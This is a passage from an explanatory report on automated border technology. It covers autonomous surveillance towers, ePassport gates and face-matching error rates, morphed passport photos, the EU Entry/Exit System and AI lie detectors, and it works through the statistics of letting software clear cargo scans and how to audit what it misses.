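Some claims go well beyond these classes. Mike Wagner, a General Dynamics vice president, told Defense One in March 2026 that the software's developers had trained it on images of people with rifles or backpacks full of "potential contraband". In Government Technology's *Authorities Deploy AI Surveillance Towers Near San Diego*, he again said the software had learned to pick out a person with a rifle or a large backpack that might hold narcotics. But FedScoop later reported that the company hoped the software would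 recognise weapons and large backpacks over time, with help from human operators. Both accounts could be true, since software trained on a category may not recognise it reliably.

Distance makes people and what they carry harder to make out. If a camera with an image 1,920 pixels wide zooms in to a one-degree view, that view is about 225 metres wide at eight miles. A person at that distance is about 15 pixels tall, and a half-metre backpack is about four pixels wide. At two miles, the person is about 58 pixels tall and the backpack about 17 pixels wide.

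Recognising a backpack would still not show that the person carrying it is smuggling. A camera cannot see inside it, and hikers and migrants also carry large backpacks. To test the claim, CBP would need to know what was in people's bags, including the bags of some people the software did not flag.

CBP tests towers, partly because a 2025 law restricts some of its money to towers that it has accepted as autonomous. By April 2026, four companies had passed its "autonomy test", which involved outside validators and Border Patrol agents, according to FedScoop's *DHS moves forward on autonomous surveillance towers at the border*. General Dynamics announced that month that CBP had certified the company's towers, according to Intelligence Community News' *GDIT’s autonomous surveillance towers attain CBP certification*. Neither article gives a pass mark or an error rate.

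Auditors provide little more information. GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that existing towers met the programme's three key requirements, for detection, availability and data transmission. It does not give the required or achieved detection rate, and it does not mention false alarms. Without these figures, nobody outside the programme can compare different companies' towers with each other or with the human-monitored cameras they replace.

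CBP wants to combine data from all its towers and sensors in one display, with algorithms that identify people and animals. GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* of February 2025 said that CBP had not yet tested these algorithms against their requirement, and that their functions for forecasting and for linking detections might not work. Some autonomous towers currently use software called Lattice to combine their data.

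### Broken cameras and frozen ground

Roughly 150 of 500 cameras on towers along the Mexican border were out of order, according to an internal Border Patrol memo that NBC News obtained in October 2024. The Independent reported that officials blamed outdated equipment and a backlog of repairs. The figure refers to cameras, and a tower can carry more than one, but some later accounts reported it as 30% of the towers.

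The outage may have been worse in part of the network. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2024) wrote in a letter that, according to its own sources, more than 66% of the cameras in the programme to upgrade the remote video systems were broken, and some towers had been out of service for more than a year. The committee acknowledged that this did not match the memo. The memo's figure is safer to use, because the committee's sources were anonymous and its letter was a political attack on the administration. General Dynamics said that the government had not hired it to maintain the towers.

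GAO found that two types of tower missed the programme's 94% availability requirement between October 2023 and March 2024, which officials blamed on a lack of money for repairs. By 2026, officials said availability had improved since the previous February because of more spare parts and new radars, cameras and power equipment.

The Border Patrol counts a camera as available if it is sending pictures, whether or not anyone is watching them. On the Canadian border, availability of the newer remote video cameras in the Detroit sector fell from about 90% in fiscal 2021 to 76% in fiscal 2024. In the Swanton sector, which covers Vermont and nearby areas, it fell from 98% to 86%. The cameras had reached the end of their service lives, and problems with the manufacturer delayed replacements. The Border Patrol has since installed new ones and expects availability to rise.

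Officials told GAO that in winter, agents struggle to install ground sensors in frozen soil and cannot move them or change their batteries. In 2005, northern sectors were replacing batteries every autumn and spring, before they ran out, so that the sensors would last through the snow. But agents still cannot move sensors if crossing routes change in winter, as they can. Officials in one sector said the threat of vehicles driving across the border increases when the shoreline freezes.

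### Makers, numbers and money

Three companies supply most of the American towers:

- **Anduril** makes the Sentry, the main autonomous tower now in use. CBP has deployed more than 350 of the standard-range version, according to Defense Daily, and has awarded the company $363 million for extended-range towers.
- **General Dynamics** says it has deployed 203 towers covering 566 miles of the two borders. In mid-2026 CBP gave it a $71 million order for new autonomous towers.
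- **Elbit**'s American subsidiary built the Integrated Fixed Towers in Arizona, which combine radar and cameras.

General Dynamics and Elbit also share a contract worth up to $1.8 billion with a third firm, Advanced Technology Systems, according to Defense Daily's *CBP Plans To Spend $1.8 Billion On New Border Surveillance Towers*. The first awards came to $67.8 million.

GAO's 2026 assessment gives the number of towers as 803 on one page and 830 on the next. The lower figure is probably right, because GAO adds 1,497 planned towers to it to reach CBP's goal of about 2,300 by March 2034. The planned towers would be long-range autonomous towers for coasts and waterways. CBP's earlier goal was 350 towers that met its requirements.

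Some figures overstate how many existing towers are autonomous. FedScoop reported that the White House budget proposal for 2027 would support 890 autonomous towers, 95 of them new. That would leave 795 existing autonomous towers, which is close to GAO's count for the whole network, a count that includes older camera towers CBP still has to upgrade. The Electronic Frontier Foundation has counted at least 585 autonomous towers along the Mexican border.

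Press reports on the 2025 funding vary even more. Government Technology wrote that Congress had directed $6 billion towards towers with artificial intelligence. In fact, the $6.168 billion in the U.S. Congress' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 90004* (2025) also pays for vehicle scanners, aircraft, biometric checks and other programmes. Defense One's figure of $2.7 billion matches the whole category of border surveillance technology in the spending plan that CBP (2026) drew up in April:

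| Surveillance technology | Planned spending |
|---|---|
| Surveillance towers | $1,297 million |
| Linear ground detection systems | $554 million |
| Communications | $323 million |
| Tunnel detection | $250 million |
| Mobile surveillance systems | $175 million |
| Cloud computing for towers | $53 million |
| Counter-drone systems | $28 million |
| **Total** | **$2,681 million** |

Towers and their cloud computing therefore account for $1.35 billion, about 22% of the $6.168 billion. GAO's figure of roughly $1 billion came from programme officials and probably reflects an earlier plan. The "linear ground detection systems" appear to be the buried fibre-optic cables, which would make them the second-largest item.

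### Poland's electronic barrier

Poland uses a different design on its land border with Belarus, part of the European Union's external frontier. It built a steel fence and added an electronic barrier of cameras and detection cables along about 200 km. Staff monitor the signals from a control centre. The fence slows people down where the equipment can detect them, which gives patrols more time to arrive. American towers in open desert have no such delay, so they have to detect people further away and track them for longer.

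The Polish Border Guard publishes the number of attempted crossings, but the count can include only attempts that people or equipment detected, so it does not show what share of all attempts were detected. Test crossings by staff, or records of people police later found inland, could help estimate how many crossings were missed.

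## How do automated passport gates decide whom to let through?

Unlike a surveillance tower, which leaves the decision to an agent, an automated passport gate opens on its own if the passport, face and watchlist checks all pass. Usually no officer has looked at the passport or asked a question. This automatic clearing is already routine at many airports. More than 260 million passengers used Britain's gates between 2008 and July 2020, according to *An inspection of ePassport gates* by the country's chief inspector of borders (Neal, 2022).

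Visitors from the EU, the United States, Japan and several other countries also receive permission to enter Britain when they pass through a gate. An officer at a desk could ask why they had come and how long they meant to stay, but the gate only checks who they are and whether anything is recorded against them. The government therefore lets only groups it considers low-risk use the gates.

### From the passport to the door

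The traveller lays the photograph page face down on a scanner, which reads the lines of letters and digits at the bottom. On most passports, the gate also uses those lines to unlock the chip, which holds the traveller's details and photograph.

The gate must then check that the chip's contents are genuine. The Home Office, which runs Britain's border, has redacted the details of its document checks, but passports follow an international standard. The issuing country calculates a short number, called a hash, from each file on the chip and signs the hashes with a secret key. The gate recalculates the hashes and checks the signature with the country's public key. Changing one pixel of the photograph would change its hash, so the check would fail.

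A perfect copy of the chip's data would pass the signature check, because the copy would include the signature. Many passports therefore also contain a secret key that nobody can read out. The gate can send the chip a random number, and only the original chip has the key needed to return the right answer.

Next, a camera photographs the traveller, and software checks that it is looking at a live face rather than a picture or a mask. A neural network turns the live image and the chip photograph into two lists of numbers, called templates. One common way to compare templates *a* and *b* is

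similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The similarity is 1 if the templates point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 if they come from two unrelated faces. If it reaches a chosen threshold, the gate treats the faces as belonging to the same person.

The gate also checks government watchlists and alerts officers to any match. Under the British procedures in the Home Office's *E-passport gates* (2019), the entry door stays shut if the traveller is ineligible or the document fails, and the exit door stays shut if the traveller's face doesn't match the passport photo. Either way, the traveller goes to an officer for an ordinary examination.

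### Impostors admitted and travellers delayed

A false match occurs when the software accepts two people as the same person, and a false non-match occurs when it fails to match two pictures of one person. If the "target" is an impostor, the hit rate is one minus the false match rate, and the false-alarm rate is the false non-match rate.

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. In the invented figures below, 100 out of a million travellers are impostors carrying the passport of someone they resemble.

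| Threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate | Impostors admitted | Genuine travellers delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 0.1% | 5 | about 1,000 |
| Medium | 1% | 0.5% | 1 | about 5,000 |
| High | 0.1% | 3% | 0.1 on average | about 30,000 |

Moving from the low threshold to the medium one stops four more impostors and delays 1,000 more genuine travellers for each extra impostor stopped. Moving to the high threshold delays almost 28,000 for each extra impostor stopped. Even at the medium threshold, only about 2% of the people the gate rejects are impostors, so an officer at the referral desk gets used to finding nothing wrong.

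Software can sometimes reach the threshold with only part of a face. During the pandemic, gates reportedly admitted passengers in masks, and Neal noted that newer algorithms can match a face from the area around the eyes alone. The Home Office said it had not identified anyone admitted in error this way.

### Error rates in American tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-matching algorithms that developers submit. Its "visa-border" test, which compares visa application photographs with live pictures from the border, is probably the closest to what a passport gate does. Published comparisons of the algorithms set each one's threshold to give one false match per million, according to ROC (2025), a company that sells such software. At that setting, the leading algorithms miss well under 1% of pairs that show the same person. The rankings change often.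 In March 2026, a new ROC algorithm came fifth in a test that compares two border pictures, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

An airport should not expect exactly these rates, because its gates may run an older algorithm or a different threshold, and passengers move, wear hats and stand in bad light. The one-in-a-million figure also describes pairs of people who were not chosen for their resemblance. But *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* explains that, because modern passports are hard to alter, an impostor may instead borrow or buy the genuine passport of someone who looks similar.

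Error rates also differ between groups of people. The main evidence is a 2019 report on nearly 200 algorithms, listed among the publications in NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With most algorithms, they were higher for people from East Asia and from East and West Africa than for people from Eastern Europe, and higher for women than for men. False non-match rates differed less, often by a factor below three. Algorithms have improved a great deal since then, so the gaps may differ in current products.

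Suppose a threshold gives one group a false match rate of one in a million and another group a rate 100 times higher. In the second group, one in 10,000 random pairs of people will match. An agency could use a higher threshold for that group, but this would delay more of its genuine travellers.

The harm from a false match depends on how an agency uses the software. In police searches, a false match can lead to an innocent person's arrest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026. At a passport gate, a false match admits an impostor, so a high false match rate for one group mainly makes that group's passports easier to misuse. Honest travellers suffer from false non-matches, which send them to the referral queue.

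### Morphed photographs

A morph is a picture that blends two people's faces so that it resembles both. Software lines up the eyes, nose and mouth in two photographs, then averages their shapes and colours. One of the two people applies for a passport with the blended picture. If the passport office accepts it, both can use the passport.

The chip checks cannot catch a morph, a photograph that blends two people's faces, when the passport is genuine and the issuing country has signed the photograph. Face matching may not catch it either. Suppose the two people's templates are unrelated, with a similarity of 0, and the morph's template lies exactly halfway between them. Its similarity to each person is then 1/√2, or about 0.71, so a gate with a threshold of 0.5 would admit both. Real morphs are rarely exactly halfway, but they only have to exceed the threshold for each person. A threshold of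 0.75 would stop this morph, but it would also reject more people whose passport photographs are several years old.

Detection software can look for signs that a passport photograph blends two people's faces, such as doubled edges around the pupils, although printing and rescanning the photograph can hide them. Software at a gate can also use the live picture to remove the traveller's features from the chip photograph, then check whether somebody else's remain. A simpler defence is for the passport office to photograph applicants itself, so that they cannot submit an edited picture.

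### How well officers match faces

The alternative to a gate is an officer who compares the traveller with the photograph. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested 30 officers who issue passports in Sydney. Thirty-four students went from desk to desk with numbered cards. At each desk, the officer typed in the student's number, saw a photograph for up to ten seconds, and decided whether it showed that student. About half the photographs showed someone else.

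The officers wrongly rejected 6% of the valid photographs and accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones. Officers with longer service did no better. On a standard face-matching test, the officers averaged 79%, compared with 81% for the general population. Some people got everything right, while others scored below 70% on tasks where guessing would give 50%. The researchers therefore suggested choosing staff for their ability to match faces.

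The task was easier than real passport control in some ways. The photographs were only a few days old, and the researchers had to pick each impostor from about 17 students of the same sex. In a second test, officers and untrained students compared recent photographs with pictures that were two years old or came from official identity documents. Together they recognised only 71% of the genuine pairs. Far fewer than half of the travellers at a real border are impostors, and this rarity probably makes officers miss more of them.

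Software probably does much better at this task. Picking the closest of 17 people would raise a false match rate of one in a million to at most about 17 in a million. Matching for sex and age could raise it further, but even a rate of one in 1,000 would be far below the officers' 14%.

Officers can still make mistakes when they review the software's results. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* examined searches in which software compares a passport application photo with a large database and lists the most similar faces. Officers who checked about 60 of these lists a day did no better than untrained students, who made errors on more than half of the lists. This task is harder than checking a traveller referred by a gate, because the software has already selected faces that look alike.

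*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018) reports an experiment closer to the situation at a gate. Participants judged whether pairs of faces matched, with each pair already labelled on screen as a match or a mismatch. They were less accurate when the label was wrong, which is consistent with automation bias. An officer who supervises a gate may therefore be least reliable when the gate makes a mistake.

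### One officer, ten gates

A British monitoring officer watches up to ten gates on a screen. The limit was five until 2017, when the Home Office raised it after a review intended to automate much of the officer's decision-making. If each passenger takes 20 seconds, 30 people pass through ten busy gates every minute, which leaves the officer two seconds for each. In that time the officer may notice two people in one gate, but can hardly compare a face with a photograph.

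The officer can override a gate and stop a passenger whom it has accepted, and Home Office procedures say that the officer is not a "machine minder". When a child aged 12 to 17 used a gate, the system prompted the officer to authorise it, and the officer was supposed to make sure that an adult was with the child. Inspectors doubted that this was realistic, because officers were rarely close enough to speak to passengers and did not always have a direct view of the gates.

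Officers are supposed to monitor gates for 30 minutes at a time, and never for more than an hour. In 2020 and 2021, some told inspectors they had monitored gates for up to three hours. The Home Office accepted a recommendation to enforce the limit and later recorded the recommendation as closed. But *A re-inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2024) reported that when inspectors visited three airports in May 2023, officers at all three regularly exceeded an hour. At Stansted, inspectors saw officers monitoring for an hour and 45 minutes.

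Two other kinds of officer support the monitoring officer. A roving officer watches the queue for trafficked children and other people at risk, and a referrals officer examines passengers whom the gates reject. Guidance recommends at least two roving officers for more than ten gates, but Stansted had one for 30 gates. At Heathrow, a roving officer said that the monitoring officer would pick up unaccompanied children, but guidance for large ports gave that task to the roving officer.

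Gates rejected many travellers for reasons unrelated to their faces. The gates at Luton and Stansted often stopped EU citizens who had permission to live in Britain, because the Home Office had not deleted records of their earlier, unsuccessful applications. Luton often needed up to four referrals officers to deal with the resulting queue. A better face-matching algorithm would not help these travellers. Local managers could not tell how many people the algorithm was rejecting, because a new computer system had stopped giving them a breakdown of the reasons for rejection.

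In about two years from 2018, the Home Office recorded 60 control breaches, in which a gate or a person let someone through in error. Gate failures caused most of them. Even if the gates handled only their long-term average of about 22 million passengers a year, that is fewer than two breaches per million passengers. But the records include only errors that somebody noticed, and a gate that matches an impostor to a borrowed passport records a normal crossing.

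### When the gates fail

Central records showed that Britain's gates were available more than 99% of the time, but one officer told inspectors that they were down about 30% of the time. The officer's estimate is probably too high, but short faults can be disruptive without lowering average availability much. Inspectors at Stansted saw four outages in two hours, the longest about 15 minutes. They also saw an exit door stick open, which could have let someone walk through unchecked. A monitoring officer left the desk, against the guidance, and stopped a passenger at the gate, then let the passenger go after a colleague confirmed that the system had cleared the last person through.

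A much larger failure began on the evening of May 7, 2024. The Home Office learned of it at about 7:45 p.m., according to a minister's statement in Parallel Parliament's *Passport e-Gates Network Outage Debate* (2024). A part of the network that controls data centre traffic had run out of capacity after a series of changes. The fault disabled the gates and, at some ports, the officers' desks.

According to Parallel Parliament, officers fell back on laptops that worked without the network and on the Warnings Index, an older watchlist system. They could still check passengers, but only one at a time, and full service did not return until just after midnight. The minister said the contingency plans had worked overall. An opposition politician pointed out that the gates had also failed three times in two months in 2021 and again in May 2023, The Press and Journal reported. Gates let a port handle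 its normal traffic with fewer officers, so the port may not have enough people to staff the desks during an outage.

Britain is introducing gates that passengers can use without scanning a passport. They are in use at East Midlands Airport and should spread across the country by early 2027, according to Burt's *Amadeus confirmed as supplier for UK contactless biometric border gates* (2026) and Euronews' *What travellers need to know about the UK's new contactless e-gates* (2026).

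Without a chip to read, a gate has to get the comparison photograph from stored records, which could make it more dependent on the network. It may also have to search many faces instead of checking one. If each comparison has a false match rate of *q*, the chance of at least one false match among N other people is

1 − (1 − *q*)^N

If one comparison in a million gives a false match, a search of 10,000 people will produce one about 1% of the time, and a search of a million people will do so 63% of the time. Searching only the passengers due to arrive that day would keep the risk much lower.

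### The EU Entry/Exit System

The EU's Entry/Exit System, which began operating in October 2025, records when visitors from outside the EU enter and leave. It replaces passport stamps with a database that includes each visitor's face image and fingerprints. Once someone has collected this data, gates and officers can use it to recognise returning visitors.

That has caused long queues. *European border queues lengthen as ees flexibility rules expire* (Corry, 2026) reports that processing a passenger now takes 90 seconds instead of 20. If 400 passengers arrive together and five desks are open, the last of them would wait about 27 minutes at the old speed and two hours at the new one. Returning visitors should take less time, because the system already has their fingerprints.

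In July 2026, airlines complained of faulty equipment and queues lasting hours, and said some flights were half-full when boarding closed (Rose, 2026, *European airlines warn of new border rules breakdown during peak travel period*). The EU acknowledged problems at 20 "difficult spots" but refused to suspend the system (Corry, 2026, *NO suspension of new EES immigration rules despite queue complaints*).

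Macdonald (2026), in *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints*, reports that some border authorities said they had to switch off the Entry/Exit System (EES) when too many people arrived. Switching it off shortens the queue, but officers cannot then collect fingerprints or face images. Visitors who cross during that time may have to register on a later trip, which would postpone part of the delay.

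Rules that had allowed some flexibility expired in September. On the first day of full enforcement, reported waits were 150 minutes in Prague and 41 minutes in Paris. In early December, the travel industry was still calling the waits "unacceptable" (Cudahy, 2026, *EES waits at Europe airports 'unacceptable,' travel sector says*). Most of these accounts come from airlines, airports and the travel press, which have reasons to stress the worst cases. They show that the system has caused serious delays at some borders, but not how long a typical visitor waits or how often the system misidentifies someone.

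### Software that tries to detect lies

Some researchers have also tried to automate the officer's questions. Between 2016 and 2019, the EU funded iBorderCtrl, a project that included software that used small facial movements to estimate how likely a traveller was to be lying. Minkin and Brandner write in *Borderline decisions?* that it was meant to support border guards' decisions.

The lie detector's developers tested it on 32 people and reported 75% accuracy, according to The Intercept (2019). They acknowledged that the group had fewer women than men and fewer Asian or Arabic participants than white Europeans. If the software judged 24 of the 32 people correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 58% to 87%, even for people like the participants.

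A reporter from The Intercept tried the system at the border between Serbia and Hungary and answered all 16 questions honestly, but the software judged four answers false, according to Techdirt's *Europe's Latest Border Security Efforts Combines Junk Science With Lie Detectors*. One person's result proves little, but it is consistent with 75% accuracy if that figure applies to each answer, since the software would then mark a quarter of an honest traveller's answers as lies.

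Such a system would mostly flag honest people. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 travellers are lying about something important, and the software classifies 75% of liars and 75% of honest travellers correctly. It would flag 75 liars and about 25,000 honest travellers, so 0.3% of those flagged would be lying (the positive predictive value).

AVATAR, a North American project, uses a kiosk with a computer-generated interviewer. According to FIS International, a commercial site, sensors record the traveller's voice, eye movements and other reactions to the interviewer's questions. There appear to be no public results on how often it misjudges ordinary travellers.

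More signals would help only if they reliably differed between liars and honest people. MIT Technology Review found "scant evidence" that the results of AI lie detectors can be trusted, and judged the psychology behind them even weaker than the research behind the polygraph. A nervous traveller may be lying, tired, afraid of flying or unused to being questioned by a machine. When a passport gate fails to match a face, an officer can compare the traveller with the photograph again, but the officer has no similar way to check a deception score, and an honest traveller has no way to disprove it.

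## How far can human review be reduced?

Border tools differ greatly in how much they leave to officers. A passport gate can admit a traveller without an officer's involvement, while a surveillance tower can only alert an agent.

| Tool | What the machine decides | What an officer must still do | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation portal monitor | Whether to sound an alarm | Find the cause, then release or hold the vehicle | The vehicle waits |
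| X-ray portal without image software | Nothing | Read the image and send a finding to the booth | The booth officer decides without a finding |
| Software that marks anomalies | Which parts of an image to highlight | Read the image and decide whether the vehicle needs a closer look | The mark has no effect |
| Software that clears scans (hypothetical) | Which images nobody reads | Read the remaining images and interview every driver | The cleared images stay unread |
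| Automated Targeting System | Each shipment's risk score and, in some places, a temporary hold | Review high-scoring shipments and inspect them | A held shipment stays put, and a low-scoring one continues to the booth |
| Autonomous surveillance tower | What to track, how to classify it and whether to send an alert | Check the picture and decide whether to send a patrol | The person keeps walking |
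| Passport gate | Whether the passport, face and watchlist checks pass | Examine the travellers it rejects | An accepted traveller enters, and a rejected one waits |

The last column shows what a staff shortage does. Towers and passport gates both flag people for an officer, but if nobody responds, the person a tower detected gets into the country, while the traveller at a closed gate stays outside. A shortage therefore leads to missed crossings at towers and queues at gates.

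In the American vehicle lanes, the booth officer's normal inspection limits the harm when nobody reads a scan. But the officer cannot see inside a fuel tank, so this inspection only partly makes up for the unread scan.

### Clearing and accusing

Software could replace an officer's judgement by automatically clearing a case or accusing someone. Automatic accusation would mean seizing a load, fining a driver or otherwise treating a case as a violation before a person had confirmed the machine's finding. None of the tools in the table does this, although an automatic hold on a shipment comes fairly close.

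When software wrongly clears a smuggler, the mistake usually stays hidden, because the smuggler has no reason to report it and the agency's records show an ordinary crossing. A driver who is wrongly accused knows it and can object. If software mistakes a spare gearbox for drugs, the driver can ask an officer to open the boot.

According to GAO, when CBP officers in secondary inspection find that a traveller is not the person in a database record, they create an override to prevent another referral for the same false match. Nobody can make a similar correction for a smuggler the system failed to flag.

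Supervisors must follow up whenever an officer does not refer a traveller who matches a law-enforcement or intelligence record, and software can alert them to these cases on their phones. Officers may therefore have to explain why they overruled a flag, but not why they didn't refer a traveller who wasn't flagged.

A false accusation can do harm even when the accused is able to object. A carrier may lose a day's work, and a traveller who does not speak the officer's language may struggle to explain. Some machine results, such as a deception score, are impossible to disprove. An agency therefore needs a person to hear the objection before it imposes a penalty. Automatic clearance needs regular testing instead, because nobody will complain about being wrongly cleared.

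Rodney Scott, now CBP's commissioner, called the Automated Targeting System "a decision support tool" in written answers published in the Senate Finance Committee's *Hearing to Consider the Nomination of Rodney Scott* (2025). He wrote that officers and specialists physically inspect the shipments the system identifies as high-risk. On this account, a person still has to establish whether a shipment flagged by the software contains anything illegal.

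That principle protects people from automatic accusation but still allows automatic clearing. Scott also wrote that the system screens all the advance data CBP receives. A shipment with a low score may get no further review before it reaches the booth, and no officer has to determine that it is legal. CBP's random checks partly make up for this, although Scott described them as a deterrent, not a way to measure what the system misses.

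### What American law means by "autonomous"

The 2025 U.S. budget law, Public Law 119-21, provides CBP with $6.168 billion for border technology. CBP may not spend this money on towers along the Mexican or Canadian border unless it has tested them and accepted that they have autonomous capabilities.

The law defines an "autonomous" system as one designed to use artificial intelligence, computer vision or similar methods to "accurately detect, identify, classify, and track items of interest" as events happen. The system must be able to make "operational adjustments without the active engagement of personnel" and without "continuous human command or control".

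The law does not list these adjustments, but turning a camera towards a radar echo would presumably count. It also does not mention sending a patrol or arresting anyone, so a tower can qualify while agents still make both decisions. The tower takes over the job of watching the screens. According to Defense One, CBP wrote in 2022 that autonomous systems were "expected to reduce the number of personnel required to monitor surveillance systems".

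The definition requires accuracy but sets no hit rate or false-alarm rate, so what counts as accurate enough depends on CBP's acceptance test, whose pass mark is not public. In effect, the law sets a minimum level of automation for new towers but no maximum.

The Intercept (2025) reported that the clause seemed to write Anduril's dominant position into law. The clause has not kept competitors out, since four companies had passed CBP's test by April 2026.

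U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119–98* (2026), enacted in June, applies the same definition and restriction to another $3.45 billion. An appropriations act from April goes further, barring CBP from using certain border security funds for any "surveillance systems that are not autonomous", not just towers. Read literally, this could rule out a new ground sensor that only sends a radio alert, or a camera that somebody has to watch.

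### The argument from volume

CBP's main argument for more automation at ports of entry is that officers cannot keep up with the images. In its April 2026 request to companies, the agency wrote that data from increased scanning "can be overwhelming for human operators", according to Washington Technology's *CBP seeks AI solutions to keep pace with rising volumes* (2026). Sabatino told Congress that CBP made more than 17 million large-scale scans in fiscal 2025, or about 47,000 a day.

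A shortage of staff to read scanner images limits what the scanners can catch. Officials at all four field offices that had preprimary scanners told GAO that they did not always have enough staff to use them fully.

Still, the number of images alone does not make human review impossible. Suppose CBP made 30 million scans a year and an officer spent 30 seconds on each, the time that Lithuanian analysts have for a railway wagon. Reading them all would take 250,000 hours. If each officer could spend 1,250 hours a year reading images, CBP would need 200 officers, less than 1% of the Office of Field Operations' staff.

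The real number would be higher, because traffic is uneven and each command centre needs enough readers for its busiest hours. CBP is considering regional command centres, which would let an officer at a quiet port read images from a busy one. That could relieve much of the pressure while officers still read every image. In June 2026, Hassan asked CBP how many staff it would need to scan every vehicle with current technology. A good answer would show how much of the problem CBP could solve by hiring more staff.

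According to MeriTalk, CBP's request describes a "human-in-the-loop model", in which people take part in the decisions, and one of its aims is to reduce the average processing time. CBP has not publicly proposed that officers stop reading images, but software that removed most images from their queue would also serve that aim. Officers would then be "in the loop" only for the images the software passed on to them.

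### If software cleared 80% of the images

Suppose an agency makes 30 million scans in a year, and 1,500 of the scanned vehicles carry contraband. Software clears the 80% of images with the lowest risk scores, and officers read the rest, which include 95% of the images with contraband.

| Group | Images | Images with contraband | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared by software | 24 million | 75 | 1 in 320,000 |
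| Read by officers | 6 million | 1,425 | about 1 in 4,200 |

Let *s* be the share of targets that the software keeps, *h*₀ the officers' hit rate when they read every image, and *h*₁ their hit rate on the images that remain. The combined system catches more than full human review only if

*s* × *h*₁ > *h*₀

If officers find 70% of targets when they read every image, they catch 1,050. If the software clears most of the images first and officers still find 70% of the targets in the remaining images, they catch about 998, or 52 fewer. To catch more than before, they need a hit rate above 73.7% (0.70 / 0.95).

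The officers' hit rate might well rise that much, because targets would be almost five times as common in the images they read. An officer who reads 400 images a shift would see a target about every 10 shifts instead of every 50. In the 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, raising prevalence from 1% to 10% added 14 percentage points to the hit rate. If a tenfold rise had the same effect here, the almost fivefold rise would add about nine points, bringing the officers' hit rate to 79%, and the combined system would catch 75% of the contraband.

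That estimate is speculative, since nobody has measured this relationship in border officers at such low prevalence. The result also depends on how the agency uses the time it saves. Officers may find more if they can spend longer on each image, but the agency may instead cut the number of readers by 80%.

The loss from clearing depends on which 75 targets the software clears. It could range from zero, if they are so well hidden that officers would have missed them all, to 75, if officers would have found every one. The loss of 52 assumes that officers would have found 70% of them, the same share as for other targets.

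An agency too short of staff for full human review may need to compare the software with the review its officers can manage without it. If officers can read only six million images and choose them at random, they will see 300 of the 1,500 targets and catch 210. The same number of officers would catch 998 if the software selected the images. The software can therefore be a large improvement for an understaffed port even if it does worse than full review.

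The agency could get the same benefit by having the software rank the images without clearing any. Officers would work down from the highest scores for as long as they had time. On a quiet night they might read most of the images, whereas a fixed clearing rule would leave 80% unread even if officers were free to read them. In a live lane, the software would have to rank each image against recent traffic, because the booth officer cannot wait until the end of the shift for a full ranking.

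Smugglers can also reduce *s*. Suppose a fifth of them switch to a hiding place that the software always clears but where officers would find 70% of loads. The software then keeps only 76% of targets, and officers need a hit rate of 92% on the remaining images to match full review. If the software keeps fewer than 70% of targets, even officers who miss nothing in the remaining images cannot match full review.

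### Looking for the 75 misses

The agency in the example would not know that the software had cleared 75 targets. It could check by searching cleared vehicles at random, but only about one in 320,000 carries contraband, so officers would have to search about 960,000 vehicles to find three on average. That is more than 20 times the roughly 43,000 referrals that resulted from CBP's preprimary scans in fiscal 2024.

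An audit that should find three targets on average will find none about 5% of the time. If the software missed one target per 320,000 cleared vehicles, searching a million of those vehicles would find about three on average. Finding none would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the software was missing fewer than one per 320,000.

Even an audit of that size would measure *s* only crudely. If the software kept 90% of targets instead of 95%, it would clear 150 of them, and the audit would find six on average instead of three. But an audit that finds three on average will find six or more about 8% of the time by chance, so the agency could not reliably tell the better software from the worse.

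All these figures hold only if officers find everything in the vehicles they search. If they find only half, the agency needs twice as many searches. GAO's *Customs and INS* (2001) reported that inspectors in two earlier American random-search programmes did not always select the sample correctly or search as thoroughly as required.

The agency can reduce the number of searches by concentrating on cleared images that scored just below the threshold. Suppose half of the 75 targets are in the top tenth of cleared images by score. About one vehicle in 64,000 in that group carries contraband, so 192,000 searches should find three. However, this method would mostly miss contraband in a new hiding place that the software does not recognise, because those images may score very low.

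Having an officer check an image takes much less work than searching a vehicle. The agency could mix a random sample of cleared images into the officers' normal queue, without telling them which ones the software had cleared. A sample of 960,000 images would give them 16% more images to read. If they flagged 0.5% of the harmless ones, the agency would have to search only about 4,800 vehicles. If they detected 70% of targets, they would find about two of the three expected in the sample, but they would probably find fewer, because the targets that software misses may also be hard for people to see.

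Seeded tests avoid the problem of rarity. The agency adds images of packages to harmless scans, as airports do with threat image projection, or drives vehicles with hidden test packages through the portal. If the software keeps 950 of 1,000 test images, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points either way. Seeded tests can also quickly reveal a fault after a software update. But they measure performance only against hiding places the testers thought of, so a high score may not apply to smugglers' newest methods.

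CBP already tests its ports covertly, but on a much smaller scale. GAO counted 213 covert tests at land ports from fiscal 2013 through 2018, about 36 a year. The tests covered forged documents, dogs and radiation detection as well as scanners, so too few involved scanners to estimate a hit rate precisely. CBP included only 78 of the 213 in comprehensive analyses.

Drugs that police find inland offer another check. CBP field offices may look up whether the suspect recently crossed at a port and review the inspection record and video. If the agency had also stored the scan and its score, it could tell whether the software had cleared a vehicle carrying drugs. These cases would not give a miss rate, because police find only some of what gets through, but they could reveal hiding places to add to the seeded tests.

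Seeded tests are therefore the most practical way to estimate *s*, while second readers and random searches are needed to look for methods that the tests leave out. Of the three, only random searches can find contraband that is invisible in the image.

### When an agency could stop reading some images

An agency would have a reasonable case for reducing human review if it met these conditions:

- It has measured the hit rates of both its officers and the software on its own scanners, with separate results for the main hiding places.
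- It stores each image with the software's score, the officer's decision and the result of any search.
- Officers keep reading a random sample of cleared images and searching some cleared vehicles for as long as the software is in use.
- Managers have decided in advance how far performance can fall before officers go back to reading everything.
- Unreadable images, and images from a scanner that the software has not been tested on, go to an officer instead of passing as clear.

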